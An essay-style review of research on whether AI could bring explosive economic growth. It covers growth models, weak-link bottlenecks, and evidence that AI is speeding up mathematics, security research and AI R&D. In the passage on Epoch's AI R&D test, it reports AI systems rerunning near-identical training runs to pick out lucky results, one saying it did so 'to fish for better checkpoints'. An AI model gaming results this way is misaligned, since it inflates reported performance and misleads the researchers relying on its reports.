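These models show which way growth would go but little about the path it would take. *GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, simulates the whole process year by year. One part converts spending on chips and research into computing power, adjusted for software quality. Another converts computing power into the share of human tasks that AI can perform, and a third calculates the effect on output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The model assumes that a single planner decides how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time.

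In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that world output could grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent a year once it can do 50 to 70 percent. These results surprised them. They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who lose their jobs never move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

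Output can grow this fast while people still do most tasks, even though GATE treats every task as essential, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. With an elasticity that low, automating 30 percent of tasks and then stopping would multiply the economy's effective labour by about 2.5 at most, however many AI workers it ran. That is enough for roughly five years of 20 percent growth. To sustain that pace, the economy has to keep automating more tasks.

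The remaining driver on Erdil and Besiroglu's list is a temporary burst of growth from fast automation, which can be explosive even if automation changes only the level of output in the end. If it made the world ten times richer over eight years, growth would average 33 percent a year and could then return to normal.

GATE's near-term forecasts are not credible, as Potlogea and Ho admit. With the model's default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The optimal investment in AI for 2025 comes out at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Assuming that investors are cautious and that developers capture only part of the value lowers optimal investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little,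 but the gap could equally mean that the model leaves out something investors can see.

GATE's known omissions would bias its results in both directions. The model leaves out any help that AI gives to science and technology outside AI itself, and so omits the idea-producing loop for the rest of the economy. It also leaves out shortages of training data, competition between firms and the slow spread of new technology, and it doesn't distinguish manual work from office work.

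### How much automation it takes

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find the tipping point. It replaces the single stock of ideas with a network of research fields, including AI software and computer chips, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive.

AI strengthens two feedback loops in this network. In the technological loop, AI contributes to research that improves software and chips, which then provide more and better AI. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In the simplest model, checking this requires only labour's share of income, the speed at which returns diminish in each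 field, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that the threshold for explosive growth is only 13 percent of tasks if AI takes over the same share everywhere. Growth responds slowly at first and then very quickly, with the long-run rate doubling when 8 percent of tasks are automated.

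The threshold is so low largely because of chips. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. As a rough calculation, suppose AI does 13 percent of the tasks in chip research. Then 1 percent more AI labour adds 0.13 percent to research effort, which, with the return of about 5, raises chip performance by 0.65 percent in the long run. Better chips run more AI, so chip research alone leads to a further increase in AI labour about two-thirds the size of the first. Once software research and reinvested output add the remaining third, the loop sustains itself.

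The result therefore depends on whether chip research stays as productive as it was during the decades of Moore's law. If part of that progress came from other industries, or if chips are approaching physical limits, the return on chip research is lower, which raises the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth rates. They also simulate a much faster case, based on recent trends in AI. If AI did all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector, the simulation would reach a singularity, the point at which the formula gives infinite output, within six years.

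Both the 13 percent threshold and the six-year illustration assume that no task is a bottleneck, because the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one. If AI does 13 percent of the tasks in a process and people do the rest, a hundredfold increase in AI labour then raises output by about 80 percent, and further increases keep raising it without limit. With an elasticity below one, extra AI labour would achieve less and less because the human tasks would hold back output. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important in practice. They show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but this condition is considerably harder to meet than the 13 percent threshold.

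They describe their finding as a claim about what is possible, which is a fair reading. One of them, Anton Korinek, now heads economic research on transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI company, though he did this work at the University of Virginia.

### Can software improve itself on the same chips?

The six-year illustration relies heavily on AI improving its own software. That takes computing power as well as clever researchers, because testing each idea requires training a model. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power by choosing their experiments more carefully. If they can, a growing number of AI researchers could keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips; otherwise, progress would stall until more chips arrived.

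Whitfill and Wu measured how the ratio of research computing to staff at four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, so researchers can easily replace computing power. In an alternative model, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity is then about zero, and adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

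The study has only 27 observations and much of its data is estimated, so it cannot settle which model is right. For instance, Whitfill and Wu take the ratio of research to training spending from a single press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and apply it to every company and year. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about even odds that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. It gives higher odds for better chip designs (65 percent) and for producing more chips (80 percent). Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation, so these odds are not an independent check on his models.

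### What infinite output means

A model in which output becomes infinite must be wrong at some point, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that it may still be accurate until then. Exponential growth describes the early spread of bacteria in a dish very well, even though the dish eventually fills up. Similarly, a hyperbolic curve could describe AI progress well for some time before a limit stopped it.

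Ord's own objection is that each round of improvement takes time, whereas the standard equations treat feedback as continuous. Engineers have to design a chip, build it and put it to use before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If no round can take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and growth cannot become infinite however much each round achieves.

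Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking at some minimum, because designing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades and improving the way a model learns takes months. That minimum would rule out infinite growth, but growth could still be explosive. If each round doubled output and took at least two years, growth would level off at about 41 percent a year, above the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

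### The appeal to history

Growth at such rates would be new, but Davidson argues that growth has sped up before. On the available estimates, annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and only a few hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. A simple curve fitted to the data since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. A more careful model by his colleague David Roodman puts the first year of growth above 30 percent at 2043, as a median estimate.

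According to the theory of ideas, growth accelerated for most of history because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. From about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they became richer. That broke the loop, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. AI would restore the loop, with computers taking the place of a growing population. This account is attractive because a single mechanism explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed.

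The evidence for the theory is thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had long been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. This fits the theory, but five regions is a small sample. Figures for ancient output are highly uncertain, and most studies of very long-run growth describe one big change around the Industrial Revolution instead of a continuous acceleration. Growth in that period was faster than Roodman's model predicts. Since 1960 it has been much slower than the model predicts, as one would expect if the loop had broken.

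Ben Jones accepts that growth accelerated but disputes using the ratio of that increase to predict another. The ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If it was 0.3 percent, growth has risen tenfold to 3 percent, and another tenfold increase, to 30 percent, can seem like a continuation of the trend. But if it was 0.03 percent, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite, yet no one would conclude that growth could now become infinite. In his view, the reliable finding is that growth once rose by about 3 percentage points. The record contains nothing like the rise of almost 30 points needed to reach 30 percent.

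Davidson concedes that the ratio is sensitive to the starting point. He answers that an economist in 1600 could have wrongly dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way, since growth had never risen by more than a fraction of a point. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks history rules out 30 percent growth, because it shows that growth rates can change greatly. But it gives no reason to expect 30 percent, and that figure has to come from the models.

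The researchers who know the models best are also unsure that explosive growth will happen. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put its probability this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They see about an even chance that widespread automation and explosive growth will both occur by 2100, but warn against confidence in this figure because it comes from applying growth models to conditions that no economy has experienced.

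## Why a few slow tasks could hold growth back

Growth becomes explosive in economists' models if machines take over new tasks fast enough, or if they replace people so easily that no task is essential. Many economists doubt that either will happen soon. Most goods and services need several kinds of work, and a machine that does some of it very well does not speed up the rest. An essential task that improves slowly therefore limits the output of the whole process, and economists call such a task a weak link.

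### O-rings and string quartets

The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The engines could not make up for the failed seal, however well they worked. Michael Kremer, partly inspired by the accident, published an O-ring theory of production in 1993, in which a product's value depends on the chances of getting each step right, multiplied together. If one step out of ten succeeds only half the time, perfecting the other nine cannot raise the overall success rate above 50 percent.

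In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) uses his own profession to show how weak links limit productivity. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, while the economist still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, asks on his blog Conversable Economist (2026) whether anyone who foresaw in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have predicted continued growth of 2 percent.

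Weak links also affect prices. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that four musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did when it was written. Musicians' pay has still risen, because concert halls compete for staff with industries where productivity has grown, so concerts have become more expensive compared with factory goods. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease. Work that does not become more productive takes up a growing share of spending, so its slow progress increasingly holds down average productivity growth.

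Suppose half of a country's workers make goods and half provide care, and people want the two in fixed proportions. Productivity rises by 4 percent a year in goods and not at all in care. At first, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year. After 50 years the factories need so few people that seven-eighths of the workforce is in care, and growth has fallen to 0.5 percent. Output per worker can never double, however productive the factories become.

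Scarcity can benefit the people who do the remaining work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because their job involves more than reading scans.

### What free software would be worth

To put a number on weak links, Jones imagines that production takes two tasks, one easy to automate and one hard. A common formula for combining them is:

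output = (a × easy^((σ − 1)/σ) + b × hard^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

"Easy" and "hard" are the amounts of each task that get done, *a* and *b* measure how important the tasks are, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is one-half, the exponents all equal −1, and the formula becomes much simpler:

1 ÷ output = a ÷ easy + b ÷ hard

This is like a job in which one task follows the other. The left side is the time needed to finish one unit, and the right side is the sum of the times spent on each task. If a machine does the easy task instantly, the first term becomes zero, but the hard task takes as long as before.

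The size of the gain follows from what the task costs. In a competitive market, a task's share of total cost, *s*, equals its share of the sum on the right. Making the task free removes that share and leaves 1 − *s* of the sum. Output is one divided by the sum, so:

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If all of it became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2 percent (1 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.02).

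For other elasticities below one, the gain is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), all raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ). The table shows this gain for software and for all the work that people could do remotely at a computer. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes the latter to be one-third of GDP.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if software is free | Output if all computer-based work is free |
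|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% higher | 19% higher |
| 0.5 | 2% higher | 50% higher |
| 0.75 | 6% higher | 3.4 times as high |
| 0.9 | 20% higher | 38 times as high |
| 0.99 | 7.4 times as high | practically unlimited |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, making 95 percent of the economy free would raise output only 3.6-fold. If it is one, no task is essential, and unlimited software alone would make everyone infinitely rich. That result is implausible, which is a good reason to think the true elasticity is below one. How far below matters a great deal, because the gains grow very quickly once the elasticity exceeds 0.5.

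Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Economists have mostly measured the elasticity between capital and labour, and the studies that Jones and Tonetti cite put it between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include some switching of tasks from workers to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Epoch AI's *GATE* model uses about 0.6, which is one reason it predicts much faster growth.

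Spending on computers provides another test. When an input becomes cheaper, its share of income rises if the elasticity is above one, because firms use so much more of it, and falls if the elasticity is below one. Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although chips kept improving enormously. This decline is what one would expect if there are weak links, but computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, and AI may not be so limited.

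The table also leaves out the gain from moving displaced workers and equipment to other tasks. If all the people and equipment that used to do the computer-based work moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful there, output at an elasticity of 0.3 would rise by about 78 percent instead of 19 percent. That equals about 29 years of growth at 2 percent, but it is a one-time increase. For growth to continue, machines have to keep taking over new tasks.

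### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti test this last point on US history. In their model, people or machines can do any task, and a firm switches to a machine once it is cheaper. They split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth covers how much better people get at a given task, plus everything else that raises productivity on all tasks, such as better-quality products. For private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put it at no more than −0.1 percent a year. The figure is so low partly because the official data already take out the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti also argue that a graduate without a computer is probably only a little better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a similar graduate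 was in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With a capital share of 0.35, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year, which is the recorded rate of TFP growth.

Replacing a worker with a machine does not raise productivity at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. Productivity rises in later years because the machine keeps improving, which the worker would not have done.

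In the frozen-automation exercise, machines keep improving at their actual pace after 1950, but no further tasks pass from people to machines. In this scenario, at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. The tasks that machines already did become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, whereas the actual share rose to 42 percent. The losses are smaller for single industries, partly because most of those calculations start only in 1987. They range from 20 percent of TFP growth in computer manufacturing to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

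This suggests that AI will add little to growth by getting better at tasks that software already does, and that its effect will depend on how many new tasks it can take on.

These estimates depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each one machines did in past decades. Its answers imply that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks passed to machines each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation drove most growth. The result is less sensitive to the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, freezing automation still removes at least 57 percent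 of TFP growth.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then project a version of the model forward, adding a feedback loop in which ideas raise output and output feeds back into research. In this version, AI can automate tasks in both research and production, and the return to research is the same one-third that Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth speeds up, but only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. These are preliminary figures from March 2026, and an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put the 2060 gain at 19 percent. The results for the next 75 years are almost the same whether machines will eventually be able to do everything or 3 percent of tasks will always need people.

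In the second scenario, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

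The simulation puts the growth explosion in 2060, but it starts in about 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, and actual growth was nothing like that. The result is better read as an explosion about 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve as computers do.

Whether growth explodes at all depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate from three growth rates and the elasticity:

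feedback = (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ output growth

Growth explodes if the formula gives a number above one. With the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent, it gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under one, so the American economy of the last 70 years was already close to the threshold, according to this model. With the computer industry's 4 percent, it gives about two. Even in the slow simulation, growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, though this takes far more than a lifetime. If the elasticity were 0.5, growth would eventually explode even at the historical automation rate.

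Weak links in this model therefore delay fast growth but do not necessarily prevent it. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year once AI has automated nearly all the weak links. He has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, but he finished the essay before the company approached him.

### Is the historical pace a fair guide?

The slow simulation is calibrated to data that end in 2023, and critics think AI has broken the pattern since. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) writes that a growth economist would have recognized the model's building blocks ten years ago. He doubts that quantities such as the return to research will stay the same when AI can search and recombine all earlier work.

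The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts the model but disputes the automation rate. He expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. In updated slides from May 2026, Jones's fastest case reaches 13 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti mention jobs that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia during a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these jobs that economic growth requires.

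His main evidence is the speed of progress on computer-based tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. Jones reports that this rose from 9 seconds in 2020 to 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours in mid-2026. This is strong evidence that the historical rate is too low for programming. It is much weaker evidence about physical work, because robots also need hardware, which factories have to build in large numbers. Bayesian Investor regards the remaining hardware problems as ordinary engineering. That may be right, but ordinary engineering can still take more than four years.

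Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This claim is too strong, because with a low elasticity, energy would still limit output if it became the scarcest input. However, an economy can expand its energy supply by building power stations faster than it can raise and train more people.

Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third kind of labour, which a country can increase by investing. But Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely at any task the machines can do. The last column of the table above covers digital workers confined to a computer. At an elasticity of 0.3, a billion of them would make the country 19 percent richer, or 78 percent if displaced workers were equally useful elsewhere. Digital workers remove the bottleneck only if they can also do the physical and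 personal work, so this reply depends on robots too.

Coey also suggests that AI could raise growth without robots, by making people better at the tasks they keep. In the model, people do their tasks without help from machines, but in practice a nurse with an AI assistant may care for more patients. If such tools made people 2 percent better at these tasks each year, growth could never fall below about 2 percent in the long run, compared with the 0.5 percent that Jones and Tonetti assume. That would avoid stagnation but would not by itself produce explosive growth.

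### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth will come within 10 to 15 years because it would require five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever gets automated, buyers and investors for the extra output, no cyber incidents that destroy economic value, and explosive technological progress from automated research.

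Fast automation across the economy has not begun. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that firms are adopting AI rapidly, but most still use it lightly or not at all. The effect on national productivity appears small so far, and the paper attributes the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to causes older than generative AI. Earlier technologies also spread slowly. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for them. AI may spread faster because people can use it through devices they already own, though this advantage does not extend to messy physical jobs.

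Fast growth requires **continued spending on what gets automated**, because of Baumol's problem. An industry's contribution to GDP growth is its own growth multiplied by its share of spending. If an industry with 10 percent of spending grows by 50 percent a year, it adds 5 percentage points to national growth. If falling prices cut its share to 2 percent, it adds only 1 point. Computers went through a milder version of this after 2000. The condition fails if people spend their gains on goods that machines cannot fully produce, such as those they value for contact with another person.

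Coey replies that innovators will aim at exactly these goods. In the Jones and Tonetti model, a single stock of ideas improves all machines in a fixed pattern, whereas a real company would earn most by automating the most expensive bottleneck. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* concludes that people who work on bottleneck tasks may face the highest risk of automation. But this incentive has existed for generations, because care and teaching have long been expensive and any inventor who could have halved the labour they need would have become rich. The historical record therefore includes some innovation aimed at bottlenecks, and it was not enough to remove them. Coey's reply is persuasive only if AI makes it possible to solve problems that money alone could not solve before.

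**Buyers and investors** have to absorb the extra output. If income moves from workers to the owners of machines, growth depends on those owners spending it or investing in more machines, as growth models usually assume they do. For now, the investment is happening. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in spending on data centres, large enough to push up the price of memory chips. But companies build data centres to sell services later, and investment on this scale would stop, possibly quickly, if the customers did not appear.

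**The absence of destructive cyber incidents** matters more in an economy with weak links, because losing an essential input lowers output far more than an unlimited supply of it would raise output. At an elasticity of one-half, unlimited software would make the country 2 percent richer. Losing nine-tenths of its software would multiply that task's term in the formula by ten, from 0.02 to 0.2, and reduce output by 15 percent. Jones therefore warns that weak links may slow AI's benefits and speed up its harms, for example if someone used AI to hack the financial system. However, this is the least convincing of the five obstacles to fast growth. An attack that destroyed 3 percent of output would set back an economy growing at 15 percent a year by only a few months. Attacks would have to be frequent, or frighten firms into using less AI, to keep growth low for long.

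**Explosive progress from automated research** also runs into weak links. Suppose half the cost of research goes on thinking and analysis, and half on experiments. If AI made the first half free, research output would double under the same formula with an elasticity of one-half. Technology would at first improve twice as fast. With a return to research of one-third, the burst would fade and leave technology 26 percent better than it would have been without the automation. To sustain the burst, AI has to keep automating experiments too, or improve itself fast enough to make up for those it hasn't automated.

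Coey objects that models like Jones and Tonetti's cannot represent AI self-improvement, because they do not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues do separate them, but they assume that there are no weak links when they derive their 13 percent threshold for explosive growth.

Moll and Imas claim that all five conditions must hold, but automated research is probably not necessary. In Trammell and Korinek's survey, automating production was enough to raise growth dramatically, even when AI did not help with research. The case against double-digit growth by 2040 can rest on slow automation of physical and personal work alone.

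That conclusion still allows for much faster growth. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent a year is a much more reasonable baseline than double digits, though they stress that this is very uncertain. Growth at that rate would be more than twice the American average since 1880 and would end stagnation by any definition. Weak links are a strong objection to explosive growth in the near future, but a weaker one to the hope that AI could end slow growth.

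### What would separate the two sides

The useful evidence for settling the disagreement is how much work people still do, not higher scores on AI tests, since Jones, Moll and Imas all expect AI to keep improving rapidly. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. They would still do 15 to 16 percent in 2035 at the historical rate of automation, or about 12 percent at the computer industry's rate. If Bayesian Investor is right, people would do hardly any of the work that growth requires by then.

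Counting tasks takes a lot of judgement, so prices may be a better guide. If weak links persist, services such as home care, nurseries and electricians' visits will become more expensive relative to other things and take a growing share of spending. Their relative prices will fall if robots are replacing the people who provide them. If the relative prices of several such services fell at once, in places where the rules allow machines to do the work, that would be hard to reconcile with the slow simulation.

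The share of income that goes to computing will also be informative, but only with more than a few years of data. If the share rises while AI gets cheaper, that would suggest AI is moving into new tasks faster than the tasks it already does lose value. Computers' share rose in the same way during the boom of the late 1990s, and extrapolating from those few years would have given the wrong forecast for the next twenty.

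## Whether AI is speeding up science and medicine

The fourth premise of the argument is that AI would speed up discovery, and hopes for this are highest in medicine. The best-known forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He expects biology and medicine to make the next 50 to 100 years of progress within 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose members are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He hopes today's children will grow up to think of disease in general as people now think of scurvy.

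### Returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks the value of extra intelligence depends on what else a task requires, just as an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He calls this value the marginal return to intelligence and names several things that limit it in biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and studies of people can take decades. Data are often too noisy to show what causes what. The body is so complex that nobody can reliably predict the effect of changing one part of it. Social constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, add further delays, and no amount of intelligence can change the laws of physics.

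These limits are weak links, like those Chad Jones describes for the whole economy. Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because a clever enough researcher can find ways around them. For example, an AI might devise a test on cells in a dish to replace a slower test on live animals.

His estimate of a tenfold speed-up rests on his view that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He gives several reasons to think better researchers would make such discoveries more often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests they come from skill rather than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of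 these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could work on them at once.

He doubts that progress could be a hundred times as fast, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time. Toby Ord makes the same point about AI development in terms of generation times.

This is a reasonable case for faster discovery, but each piece of evidence has another explanation. Successful scientists attract more money and better students, which also helps them succeed again. Amodei himself says some discoveries came late because other scientists did not support promising work, and more intelligence would not necessarily have persuaded them. The claim that the rest of medicine mostly follows from such discoveries is also weaker than it sounds. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, but regulators did not approve a treatment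 based on it until late 2023.

Amodei's later writing mainly concerns when powerful AI will arrive. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In his 2026 essay about AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing in about 2027. If they did, the medical progress he forecast would be expected between 2032 and 2037. Researchers at Google DeepMind are more guarded about what any AI could achieve. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that even a superintelligence would not be certain to cure ageing.

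### Mathematics and computer science

If physical experiments hold research back, AI should do best in fields that need none, and in 2026 it did. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's maintainers certified it as correct the next day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

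A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver is given many conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and must decide whether any combination of true and false satisfies them all. With *n* statements there are 2^*n* combinations, so each extra statement doubles the work of trying them all. Under the hypothesis, better methods could slow this growth, but the hardest puzzles would always take at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. OpenAI's came with a proof in Lean, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic says its model found the core of the algorithm with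 no human input.

A field can produce a few famous results while moving at its usual pace, so it helps to count discoveries as well. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the rate of public discoveries in 2026 with earlier years. Discoveries of security flaws in software rose most. In the data-transfer tool cURL, the annual rate in the first half of 2026 was about 8 times that of 2025. In the encryption software OpenSSL, it was about 11 times the 2025 rate by early August. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew far more slowly, perhaps because many of the new finds matter less or because attackers take time to catch up.

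Mathematics has sped up too, but it is harder to say by how much. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and researchers solved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. In the months after he revised the list in December 2025, AI helped solve one problem and answered half of another, and three mathematicians solved a third problem.

By contrast, the chess program Stockfish, planning software and the theoretical limit on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices all improved no faster than before. This counts against a simple version of Amodei's view, because none of that work needs a laboratory and a computer can measure most of the results. The difference may be that companies spent more on finding security flaws, or that AI developers are keeping better algorithms secret, though secrecy is a poor explanation for chess. Not needing physical experiments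 seems to help AI, but it doesn't guarantee faster progress.

Cost should become less of a limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and an ordinary university department could afford work that only the richest companies can afford now.

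### Can AI do AI research?

AI research needs expensive computing time but no cell cultures or patients, so its practical demands fall between those of mathematics and biology. It matters more than its size suggests because AI can help build better AI, which can then help with further improvements.

Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the AI systems had not seen the paper that describes it. Each system had to come up with an idea, run the experiments and interpret the results. It had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access.

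OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by copying older techniques, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a technique that did not improve performance. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs and picked out lucky results, so a person would have to check everything they reported. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models had probably learned the human method from their training data but still failed to match it, so the difficulty was not just a lack of ideas.

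Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a more open task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out work by itself. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing time for experiments. The scientists who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a major conference. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

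The agents did all the engineering without help but failed at judging what was worth doing. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, so they may have preferred their own approach. But a second system made nearly all the same mistakes.

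The company Prime Intellect reports a similar result from a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Some systems did far better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method.

These tests concern AI working alone. A company may still speed up a great deal when its researchers work alongside AI, and the best evidence that this has happened is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. They are confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, does not explain this, and they tentatively attribute about 80 percent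 of the current acceleration to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more productive the researchers must have become. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through both better software and more training compute. If each supplied half the growth before, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total:

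before: 1 (training compute) + 1 (software) = 2
after: 1 (training compute) + 3 (software) = 4

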